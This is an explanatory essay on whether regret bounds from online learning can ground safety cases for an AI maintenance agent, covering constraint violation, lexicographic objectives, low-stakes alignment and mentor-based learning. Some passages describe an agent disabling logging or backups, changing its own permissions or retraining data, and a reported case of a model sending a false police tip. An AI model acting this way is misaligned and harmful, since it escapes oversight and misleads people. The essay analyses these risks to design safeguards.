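The agent must also learn of a deletion before it runs the same procedure again. If it runs one job per second and someone notices each deletion only after an hour, a procedure can fail 3,600 times before the agent removes it, and nine procedures can fail 32,400 times in total.

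A limit of nine deleted databases is a useful safety claim for a company that could survive that many, because it caps the total damage at nine million dollars however long the agent runs. It does not protect a company that the first deletion would bankrupt. No other algorithm would do much better, because any learner has at most a 1/8 chance of avoiding every catastrophe against the halving adversary, even with full information.

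The limit also grows with the number of actions. If the agent chooses among all the variants of a procedure that has ten on-off settings, N is 1,024 and the guarantee allows 1,023 catastrophes. Sinha and Vaze (2025), in *Beyond Õ(√T) Constraint Violation for Online Convex Optimization with Adversarial Constraints*, give a bound that depends on N only through its logarithm. In their version of the problem, each action has a cost and a violation between 0 and 1 in every round, the learner has full information about both, and at least one action never violates the constraint. Their algorithm runs Hedge on the cost plus a weighted violation, with a weight that grows exponentially as violations accumulate. For any β between 0 and 1, it guarantees

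$$\text{regret of order } \sqrt{T\ln N} + T^{\beta}, \qquad \text{violation of order } T^{1-\beta}\ln N\ln T.$$

| β | Regret | Total violation |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 3/4 | 31,600 | 32 |
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1 |

*A million rounds, with constants and logarithms omitted.*

Reducing the violations to almost nothing raises the regret bound to a dollar per job, which is no better than always making the largest routine error. With ten procedures, removal gives a better guarantee, since it limits violations to nine without requiring a higher regret. Sinha and Vaze's method becomes more attractive when there are many thousands of actions.

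### When no procedure is flawless

If every procedure has some chance of deleting the database, an agent that keeps removing procedures will eventually have none left, so it has to compare their risks to keep working. With full information and an independent one-in-a-million chance per procedure and round, the agent removes the last of ten procedures after 2.9 million rounds on average, or 34 days at one decision per second.

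If avoiding a catastrophe has absolute priority, even a minute reduction in risk outweighs any routine gain. Suppose deleting the database would cost a company a million dollars. Procedure A costs a dollar per job and has a one-in-a-million chance of deleting it, while procedure B is free and has a chance of 1.000001 in a million. Under this rule, the company must choose A. Over a trillion jobs, it would spend a trillion dollars to prevent one deletion on average.

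Routine losses matter only when two procedures carry exactly the same risk of catastrophe. Real risks aren't rounded and can take any value between 0 and 1, so such ties almost never happen. They do happen in models where someone has assigned the risks. In an example by Shakerinava and colleagues, every move from certain states carries the same 10% risk, so the agent sometimes faces two equally risky routes and takes the one with the higher reward.

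Counts of past catastrophes tie more often than probabilities do, but whether they tie depends largely on luck. If two procedures each have a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe per round, their counts after a million rounds are equal about 31% of the time. Otherwise, the rule selects the procedure that happened to have fewer catastrophes. If the chance is one in a thousand, the counts tie less than 1% of the time, so luck nearly always determines the choice, even when one procedure has much lower ordinary losses.

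To rank procedures by their true risks, the agent would have to estimate them, and a risk of p per round produces direct evidence only about once every 1/p rounds. Distinguishing a risk of one in a million from two in a million, with a 5% chance of error either way, takes about 16 million trials of each procedure and costs about 48 deleted databases in all. The sampling error after n rounds is about $\sqrt{p/n}$, so detecting a small difference Δ takes around

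$$n \approx \frac{p}{\Delta^2}$$

rounds. For A and B, which differ by one in a trillion, that is 10¹⁸ rounds. At one decision per second it would take 32 billion years, and each procedure would cause about a trillion deletions in that time. The strict rule is thus most expensive to follow when the choice matters least.

### Algorithms that learn in order of priority

Bandit algorithms designed for ranked objectives avoid this problem by allowing approximate ties. *Lexicographic Multiarmed Bandit* (2019) describes an algorithm that estimates every objective for every action and narrows the choice one objective at a time, treating actions as tied if they lie within a tolerance ε. Its regret is of order $T^{2/3}$, ignoring logarithms. This rate comes from balancing two sources of regret. Estimating an objective to within ε takes about 1/ε² trials per action, and tolerating a difference of ε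 adds up to εT regret over the run. The sum is smallest when ε is about $T^{-1/3}$, which makes both terms about $T^{2/3}$.

For a million rounds, this tolerance is about 1%. If the top-ranked objective is avoiding deletions, the agent may treat a procedure that deletes the database once in a hundred jobs as tied with one that never deletes it, then choose the riskier procedure because it's cheaper. Ignoring constants, the bound allows 10,000 excess deletions over the million rounds.

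Later work still bounds regret separately for each objective. *Beyond the Lower Bound* (2025) does so for a finite list of actions, and *Efficient Online Lexicographic Generalized Low-Rank Matrix Bandits* (2026) does so for actions described by matrices. With separate bounds, lower routine losses can't offset catastrophes in a combined total, as they can with a single penalized loss. But regret on the top objective still counts excess catastrophes, and it can grow with the length of the run.

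*Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse, Hammond and colleagues, 2022) presents algorithms that train an agent to maximise one reward, then a second without giving up any of the first, and so on. It proves that the algorithms converge to policies that are optimal in this order, and uses them to impose safety constraints. Like the results on finite penalties, this convergence result doesn't limit catastrophes during learning.

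Strict ranking also has a theoretical advantage over constraints on average risk. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that in a finite environment where future rewards are discounted in every objective, some policy that never randomises is optimal from every starting state. Under a constraint on average risk, the best policy may have to randomise and may depend on where the agent starts.

### Thresholds

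Approximate ties have a logical flaw. Suppose the ten procedures have risks of 1, 2, 3, and up to 10 in a million, and the agent treats a difference of one in a million as a tie. Each procedure then ties with the next. If the riskier of each pair is slightly cheaper, the agent can move step by step from the safest procedure to one that is ten times as dangerous, without ever accepting a difference it counts as significant.

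A fixed threshold avoids this. The company rejects every procedure whose risk exceeds α per round and chooses the cheapest of the rest. The agent no longer pays a trillion dollars to prevent one deletion, as long as both procedures are under the threshold. However, α is a rate, so the permitted number of catastrophes grows with the length of the run. If α is one in a million, a million jobs can cause one deletion on average, and the chance of at least one can be 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, α has to be about one in a hundred million. By the earlier 3/p rule, confirming this takes 300 million clean runs of each procedure, or about nine and a half years at one per second.

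The company also has to decide whether the threshold applies to each job or only to the average across jobs. An average threshold of one in a million lets the agent use a procedure with a risk of one in a thousand, provided it does so only once every thousand jobs and the other jobs carry no risk.

When an adversary sets the outcomes, an average threshold also conflicts with sublinear regret, as the previous section mentioned. Mannor, Tsitsiklis and Yu (2009), in *Online Learning with Sample Path Constraints*, show why with a game in which the learner wants a high reward but must keep its average penalty at or below zero in the long run:

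| | Good round | Bad round |
|---|---|---|
| Bold action | Reward 1, penalty −1 | Reward 1, penalty 1 |
| Cautious action | Reward 0, penalty −1 | Reward −1, penalty −1 |

The adversary plays bad rounds until the learner has used the bold action at most 75% of the time so far. If that never happens, the average penalty stays above 0.5 and the learner breaks the constraint. Once it has happened, the adversary plays good rounds until good and bad rounds are equally common, and then starts again. Just before each restart, always being bold would have earned 1 per round with an average penalty of zero. The learner has been cautious in at least an eighth of the rounds, so it has earned at most 7/8 per round, and its regret grows in proportion to T. It couldn't know during the bad rounds that later good rounds would make its caution unnecessary.

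Mannor and colleagues also determine what a learner can achieve, assuming that for any mixture of rounds the adversary plays, some mixture of the learner's actions would satisfy the constraint. In this example, the learner can guarantee an average reward of 1 minus the share of bad rounds. When half the rounds are bad, that is 0.5, compared with 1 for the best fixed action. They prove that with a single constraint, no strategy can guarantee more.

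For bandit problems in which an adversary chooses both losses and constraints, *Truly Adapting to Adversarial Constraints in Constrained MABs* (2026) reports that the best existing algorithms keep constraint violations sublinear but compare the learner with only a fraction ρ/(1 + ρ) of the optimal reward, where ρ measures the margin by which the learner can satisfy the constraint. If the constraint is a very low limit on the catastrophe rate, this fraction is tiny. With a limit of one in a million, for example, ρ is at most one in a million, because the rate can't fall below zero. The learner is then guaranteed only about a millionth of what the best permitted strategy would earn.

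### What a bound on total violation permits

Most recent work avoids Mannor and colleagues' result by comparing the learner only with actions that satisfy the constraint in every round. The learner may still violate the constraint, because it learns each round's constraint only after choosing. The bounds limit the total violation, using the stricter sum in which slack in one round doesn't offset a violation in another.

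Balasundaram, Mahendran and Vaze (2026), in *Breaking the O(√T) Cumulative Constraint Violation Barrier while Achieving O(√T) Static Regret*, study decisions that are points in a plane, such as a choice of backup interval and batch size. After each round, the algorithm takes a gradient step and then moves to the nearest point that satisfies all the constraints so far. Each violation means that the new constraint has cut a piece off the permitted region. A wide cut removes area and a narrow one shortens the perimeter, and the region starts with a limited amount of both. With G as the largest steepness and D as the region's diameter, they prove that the total violation is at most

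$$4\,G D\,T^{1/3},$$

while regret stays of order $\sqrt{T}$. For a million rounds, the limit is 400GD.

They conjectured that the algorithm's true total violation in the plane doesn't grow with T. A few months later, the same three researchers ruled this out in *Lower Bound on the Cumulative Constraint Violation for the OGD+Projection algorithm* (2026) by constructing a sequence in the plane on which the total violation is at least of order $T^{1/4}$. In higher dimensions, the exponent rises towards 1/2.

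That construction also shows why total violation is a poor measure of catastrophes. Over a million rounds in the plane, the learner crosses the boundary about 31,600 times, ignoring constants, each time by only 1/2,000 of the region's radius. The total is small because each violation is small. If any step across the boundary deleted the database, the same sequence would cause about 31,600 deletions. Counting each deletion as a full unit of violation would make the violation jump at the boundary, but these bounds assume that violations grow gradually.

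Sridharan and Yoo (2024), in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, set a stricter goal that suits catastrophes better, requiring the learner to satisfy an unknown safety constraint in every round, with high probability. Their algorithm estimates the constraint by regression and chooses cautiously where the estimate is uncertain. For linear constraints, its regret is of order $\sqrt{T}$. In general, the regret depends on a measure of how hard it is to learn safely, and they prove that this dependence is necessary. The learner must also know a family of models that contains the true constraint, so that results from one action reveal something about others, which they would not do for ten unrelated maintenance procedures.

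### Safety proposals with ranked objectives

Some recent proposals for AI safety give strict priority to moral rules rather than to a count of catastrophes. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes a ranked set of requirements, in which an AI system considers a lower level only after satisfying those above it. For example, a robot may refuse to drive to get coffee if that would violate the higher rule "don't kill". As the paper acknowledges, such rules are much harder to apply when outcomes are uncertain. Driving always carries some risk of killing someone, so a robot that strictly minimised this risk would never drive to get coffee. According to the paper, this problem is solvable if the surrounding infrastructure can bring the system to a safe state.

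Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, proposes five objectives for an AI assistant that remains open to correction and shutdown. In order of priority, the assistant should wait for human approval, keep its off switch working, tell the truth, avoid irreversible side effects and do its task. Nayebi calls the combination lexicographic, but it is a weighted sum,

$$\sum_{i=1}^{5}\alpha_i U_i, \qquad \alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \dots > \alpha_5 > 0,$$

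in which the task's utility can't exceed a limit B in either direction. With large enough gaps between the weights, no possible gain on the task can compensate for a failure on a safety objective. The ranking therefore relies on finite penalties that exceed a bounded gain, like a penalty above T in the repeated game. For a single decision, Nayebi proves that every optimal assistant waits for approval, keeps its off switch working and tells the truth.

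The theorem for several decisions also allows for errors in learning the objectives and in planning, but its assumptions are very restrictive. With a discount factor γ, each of three safety margins, computed from the weights, must exceed

$$e = \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,B_{\max}, \qquad B_{\max} = \alpha_1+\alpha_2+\alpha_3+\alpha_4+B\alpha_5.$$

By the definitions of the margins, $\alpha_1$ must then exceed 2e and each of the next three weights must exceed e, so $B_{\max}$ is more than 5e. Given the formula for e, this means the discount factor γ must be below 1/11. An assistant that meets the theorem's conditions therefore gives a reward two steps ahead less than 1% of the weight of an immediate one, whereas reinforcement learning often uses discount factors around 0.99.

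Nayebi's upper bound on the probability of a safety failure also contains a factor that grows roughly like $\gamma^{-T}$. For ten decisions with γ below 1/11, this factor is at least 2.6 billion. The learning and planning errors would have to be billions of times smaller than the safety margins for the theorem to guarantee even that a failure within ten decisions is less than certain.

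## When can a safety argument rest on a regret bound?

A company can keep the same guarantee and change the agent's surroundings so that no single decision can cause a catastrophe. Researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend, call such a setting low-stakes. If people care very little about any small number of decisions, only the average behaviour over a long period matters, which is what a regret bound limits.

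### Low-stakes alignment

An AI system can fail because its training objective is bad, or because it encounters situations unlike those it trained on. In a low-stakes setting, the second problem largely disappears. The system may do badly for a while when its inputs change, but its developers keep collecting data and retraining it, and the mistakes in the meantime do little harm. The developers can then concentrate on finding a good objective, though they still have to deal with catastrophes separately.

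The formal version needs a utility function with a long view. Let $U_t(y)$ be the expected utility if the system gives output y in round t and then behaves as intended in every later round. The stakes, ρ, are the largest possible difference in $U_t$ between two outputs. The latency, k, is the number of rounds before retraining catches up, so the developers can train on everything up to round t before the decision in round t + k. The goal is a total utility that falls short of an aligned system's by at most the order of

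$$\rho k\sqrt{T}.$$

Because $U_t$ counts everything that follows from a decision, ρ includes lasting damage. Unlike ordinary regret, this measure counts all the later failures against an agent that wipes its own access credentials. Write $y_t$ for the system's output and $y_t^*$ for the aligned one. Since $U_t(y_t)$ already assumes aligned behaviour from round t + 1 onwards, it equals $U_{t+1}(y_{t+1}^*)$. When we add up the rounds, the intermediate terms cancel:

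$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(U_t(y_t^*) - U_t(y_t)\right) = U_1(y_1^*) - U_T(y_T).$$

The right-hand side is the utility of being aligned throughout minus the utility the system achieves. The left-hand side is a sum of one-round regrets, each at most ρ, so online learning can address it.

However, if damage lasts for the rest of the run, ρ grows with the length of the run. If losing credentials costs a dollar on every remaining job, ρ is about T dollars, and the bound exceeds the total value of the jobs.

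The product ρk is roughly the most damage the system can do before retraining catches up, and the bound is useful only if this is small compared with the total value at stake. Suppose each decision is worth one unit, ρ is 1, k is 1,000 and the constant in the bound is 1. The bound then equals the total value after a million rounds, so until then it is no better than assuming the system achieves nothing. The average shortfall falls to 0.1 per round when

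$$T = \left(\frac{\rho k}{0.1}\right)^2 = 10^8,$$

which takes just over three years at one decision per second. If a single decision could cost a million units, it would take 10²⁰ rounds, or about three trillion years.

### The cost of late feedback

For convex losses, letting k learners take turns, as in the fleet of agents, reduces the factor of k to its square root. Each learner makes T/k decisions, so their total regret is of order

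$$k\,\rho\sqrt{\frac{T}{k}} = \rho\sqrt{kT}.$$

In the example, the average now falls to 0.1 after 100,000 rounds, or 28 hours instead of three years.

Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013) explain in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback* why no method can do fundamentally better under full information. An adversary can keep the losses fixed within each block of k rounds, so the learner gets no useful feedback during a block and each bad choice can add k times as much loss. They don't know whether the same limit holds under bandit feedback, because a learner could try different actions within a block and combine what it learns.

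Real delays vary, so Joulani and colleagues give each decision to any copy of the algorithm that isn't waiting for feedback, and start a new copy if every existing one is waiting. *A Reduction from Delayed to Immediate Feedback for Online Convex Optimization* (2026) gives a bound of order $\sqrt{D}+\sqrt{T}$, where D is the sum of all the delays. If every delay is k rounds, D is kT, which gives the same rate as before. A single very late report adds little to D, so it barely changes the bound.

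That is less reassuring if reports of serious harm are the ones that arrive late. Joulani and colleagues' guarantee for adversarial losses assumes that the delay doesn't depend on the learner's choice. A maintenance command that switches off logging violates this assumption, because the damage it causes isn't logged.

Delay increases regret much less when the losses are independent draws from a fixed distribution. Joulani and colleagues show that delay then adds an amount proportional to the number of results still outstanding, instead of multiplying the regret. But a company that relies on this bound gives up the worst-case guarantee, which was the main reason to use a regret bound in a changing environment.

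### From convex losses to neural networks

Modern AI systems are neural networks, whose losses aren't convex, so the proof for gradient descent doesn't apply to them. The argument for expecting a similar bound is informal. If gradient descent fails to find the best network, it probably handicaps aligned and unaligned systems alike. Developers could therefore compare the system with the best one that training can find, rather than a perfect one. Any satisfactory alignment method would also have to come with an explanation of why an aligned network isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one, which is most of what the regret argument requires.

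The comparison also differs from ordinary regret because the aligned system in this argument improves as training proceeds, while standard bounds use a fixed comparator. To handle this, developers could compare the system with the single most capable aligned system at the end of training, or use bounds that compare a learner with a systematically altered version of itself. They also can't calculate the true $U_t$, because the consequences of some decisions take years to appear. The most they can expect is a system that does as well as an aligned one by their best current estimates.

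These arguments make a bound plausible, but they don't give its constant or the number of rounds it needs. Without those numbers, a reviewer can't repeat the calculation that gave 10⁸ rounds.

The low-stakes assumption also leaves some dangers in place. Each decision may be harmless while thousands of them together make the world worse in ways that nobody understands. A regret bound covers this harm only if the training signal assigns the right loss to each small step. The signal therefore has to be right in every new situation, even though the system never has to generalize far beyond its experience. In practice, a training method that works well when stakes are low might also raise the stakes, for example by giving the system influence over its own training data.

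### What keeps the stakes low?

A company can lower ρ by limiting what one action can do or by making its effects reversible. If the maintenance agent's database can now be restored from a backup for 2,000 dollars, the loss range falls from a million dollars to 2,000. With the usual tolerance of one dollar per job, Hedge's required horizon, which grows with the square of the range, falls from 36,500 years to 53 days.

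This assumes that someone notices each deletion before the next job. If noticing takes an hour, the agent does 3,600 jobs in the meantime and could make deletions that cost $7.2 million to restore, which is more than the original catastrophe would have cost. The worst-case horizon also becomes about 3,600 times as long, or 525 years. Noticing within a minute would shorten it to about nine years.

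Detection can be slow in practice. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Anthropic AI model sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website on July 18, 2026, and police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the real-world impact of this and similar cases as minimal. However, an agent making one decision per second would make about seven million decisions in the 81 days between the tip and the notification.

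The limit on ρ also has to hold in every situation that the agent can bring about. Switching off the backups may cost almost nothing if someone switches them on again at once. But if the agent deletes the database while they are off, the company loses a million dollars. Two commands in a row that each seem to risk little can defeat a safeguard that works against either one alone. The company would have to prevent the agent from changing its own permissions, the backups or the data used to retrain it.

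In such an argument, most of the evidence for safety comes from engineering. Tests of the permissions and backups show that no decision can cost more than 2,000 dollars. The regret bound then shows that the agent's average losses will eventually be close to those of the best procedure.

### Average and total guarantees

When some decisions can still cause irreparable harm, an average close to zero isn't enough. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe in round t is $1/\sqrt{t}$. By the millionth round it has fallen to one in a thousand, and it keeps falling towards zero. Yet the expected number of catastrophes in the first million rounds is

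$$\sum_{t=1}^{1{,}000{,}000}\frac{1}{\sqrt{t}} \approx 2\sqrt{1{,}000{,}000} = 2{,}000.$$

Even if we ignore the first 10,000 rounds as a trial period, about 1,800 remain.

Multiplying the chances of safety in each round doesn't help if we then average the result. Plaut and colleagues discuss earlier work that bounds regret on the geometric mean of the payoffs, which is the constant payoff that would give the same product. If each payoff is the chance of getting through a round safely, a geometric mean of 0.999999 over a million rounds means only a 37% chance of avoiding a catastrophe altogether.

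This is why Plaut and colleagues, as mentioned earlier, measure regret by the chance of getting through the whole run. If $m_t$ is the chance of getting through round t safely with the mentor's action, and $s_t$ the chance with the agent's own, the regret is

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T} m_t - \prod_{t=1}^{T} s_t.$$

Regret is subconstant if its expected value goes to zero as the planned run length, T, increases. This doesn't mean that risk disappears during a run, since the agent can't undo risks it has already taken. An agent with a longer planned run starts with stricter rules about when to ask for help. Liaw and Plaut's abstaining learner, by contrast, attempts more unfamiliar jobs when its planned run is longer.

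### Learning with a mentor

An agent that asked the mentor in every round would have no regret, but it would never become self-sufficient. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of rounds with a question to go to zero. Their first theorem shows that this is impossible in general. If the number of questions grows more slowly than the number of rounds T, the worst-case expected regret approaches 1, so the agent may be almost certain to cause a catastrophe even when the mentor is certain to avoid one.

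In the proof, each situation is described by a number between 0 and 1, and there are two possible actions. The proof divides the interval into equal sections and randomly picks which action is safe in each one, so advice about one section gives no information about the others. The wrong action is slightly risky in the middle of a section and harmless at its edges, so the risk doesn't change abruptly between similar situations.

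With 10,000 sections, for example, the wrong action can carry a risk of at most one in 20,000. Suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions in a million rounds. It learns the safe action in at most a tenth of the sections and has to guess in the rest. It takes the wrong action in about 450,000 rounds, at an average risk of one in 40,000 each time, so its chance of getting through the run is about $e^{-11.25}$, or one in 77,000.

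The adversary has to choose many more sections than there are questions, but far fewer than there are rounds. With a million sections, the risk of each mistake would be so small that even an agent that was always wrong would have at least a 60% chance of getting through. Such a choice is possible whenever the number of questions grows more slowly than T.

The positive theorem also assumes that the agent knows a class of rules containing the mentor's rule, and that this class is simple enough to learn by ordinary online learning. One measure of simplicity is the Littlestone dimension, which for rules with yes-or-no answers is the number of mistakes an adversary can force on the best learner. If it is finite, the theorem holds whatever situations the agent meets. Another measure is the VC dimension, the largest number of situations that the rules can label in every possible way. A finite VC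 dimension is enough if the situations don't concentrate too heavily on a few cases.

The algorithm runs a version of Hedge over a finite list of candidate rules. It asks the mentor at random times and uses the answers to update the rules' weights. Before acting on a rule's recommendation, it looks for a similar past situation in which the mentor took the same action, and asks the mentor if it finds none. Hedge limits the number of mistakes, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits the risk of each one.

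Suppose one number again describes each situation and the run lasts a million rounds. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, and each adds at most 0.0001 to the chance of a catastrophe. The total is 1%. In exchange, it asks the mentor about 100,000 questions. The costs rise quickly when a situation takes more numbers to describe:

| Numbers describing a situation | Extra chance of catastrophe | Share of rounds with a question | Rounds until the extra chance is 1% |
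|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 1 million |
| 2 | 6% | 25% | 10 billion |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 10⁴² |

*The middle columns are for a million rounds. Constants and logarithms omitted.*

The size of a catastrophic loss, M, doesn't appear in this guarantee, because the guarantee limits a probability. But a large L weakens it much as a large M weakens a regret bound. Plaut and colleagues assume that if two situations are a distance d apart, taking the mentor's action for one situation in the other changes the chance of safety by at most Ld. Suppose two maintenance jobs are 0.01 apart, and the right command for one would certainly delete the database in the other. L is then at least 100. If it is exactly 100, the 1% in the first row becomes 100%, and the agent would need 10¹² rounds instead of a million to bring it back to 1%.

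The agent doesn't need to know L, and it never observes how risky its actions were. The guarantee therefore holds for any pattern of risks that satisfies the assumption. Some such assumption is necessary, because if every departure from the mentor's action could be fatal, even simple rules and well-spread situations would not be enough.

Like any regret bound, this one limits loss only relative to a comparator, here the mentor, so it can support a safety argument only if the mentor is safe. Plaut and colleagues suggest that people should perhaps avoid high-stakes applications that have no reliably safe mentor.

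The company also wants the agent to be useful, which avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to useful work. The agent earns a reward between 0 and 1 in each round, and its actions can permanently change which situations it faces later. Its performance is compared with that of a mentor who starts in the same situation but acts in a separate run. If the agent permanently loses its ability to earn much reward in the first round and the mentor doesn't, the regret includes nearly every later reward that the agent misses. Arora and colleagues wanted policy regret to make this kind of comparison, and access to a mentor makes a sublinear guarantee possible here.

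The proof shows that regret on rewards is at most T + 1 times the agent's regret on the chance of avoiding catastrophe, summed over the rounds. If this summed regret goes to zero as T grows, regret on rewards grows more slowly than T. The reward guarantee alone would still be weak protection against a late catastrophe, because an agent that fails in the last round loses at most one unit of reward. The separate limit on catastrophes covers that case.

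Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It has to measure exactly how similar two situations are, which amounts to detecting unfamiliar inputs perfectly, and that is an open problem. It also has to observe the full situation and search a very large list of rules. With many dimensions, both the regret and the number of questions are barely sublinear. They expect that starting with a set of recorded examples could considerably reduce the number of questions.

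### Questions for a reviewer

Suppose the company's safety case for the maintenance agent relies on the claim that average regret is at most 0.0011 per job after a million jobs. This is Hedge's standard bound for ten procedures, with losses scaled to lie between 0 and 1. A reviewer should ask seven questions before accepting the bound as evidence of safety.

1. In what units is the regret? If 1 stands for a dollar, the agent loses at most about a tenth of a cent more per job than the best procedure. If it stands for a deleted database, the bound allows about 1,100 dollars per job.

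2. What is the largest loss that the bound assumes, and what enforces it? Permissions that the agent can't change are good evidence. A list of past losses is much weaker, because it may not include the worst one.

3. When does the guarantee apply? An agent with a learning rate tuned for a million jobs has a much worse bound if the company stops it early. After the first thousand jobs, the bound on average regret is 0.54, which is 537,000 dollars per job if the worst loss is a million.

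4. What is the comparator, and how safe is it? Low regret is no evidence of safety if even the best procedure is dangerous. The reviewer should also check whether the comparison includes damage that the agent does to its own later options.

5. What does the agent observe, and how soon? The figure of 0.0011 requires the losses of all ten procedures after every job. If the agent sees only its own loss, the bound for Exp3 is 0.0068. With full information that arrives 1,000 jobs late, Hedge's bound rises to 0.034. If a harmful action can delay or suppress the report of its own effects, neither figure may apply.

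6. Does the bound limit an expected value, or does it hold with a stated probability? An expected number of catastrophes of 0.01 is useful, because it means that the chance of having any is at most 1%. An expected number above 1 gives no such limit. A bound that holds with 99% probability may also be too weak, since the catastrophe may fall within the remaining 1%.

7. How many catastrophes could happen without violating the bound? The reviewer can divide the bound on total regret by the cost of one catastrophe. Here the result is 1,073 more than the best procedure would have caused. If the company couldn't survive even one, the claim doesn't support deploying the agent, and the company needs evidence that limits the chance of the first catastrophe.
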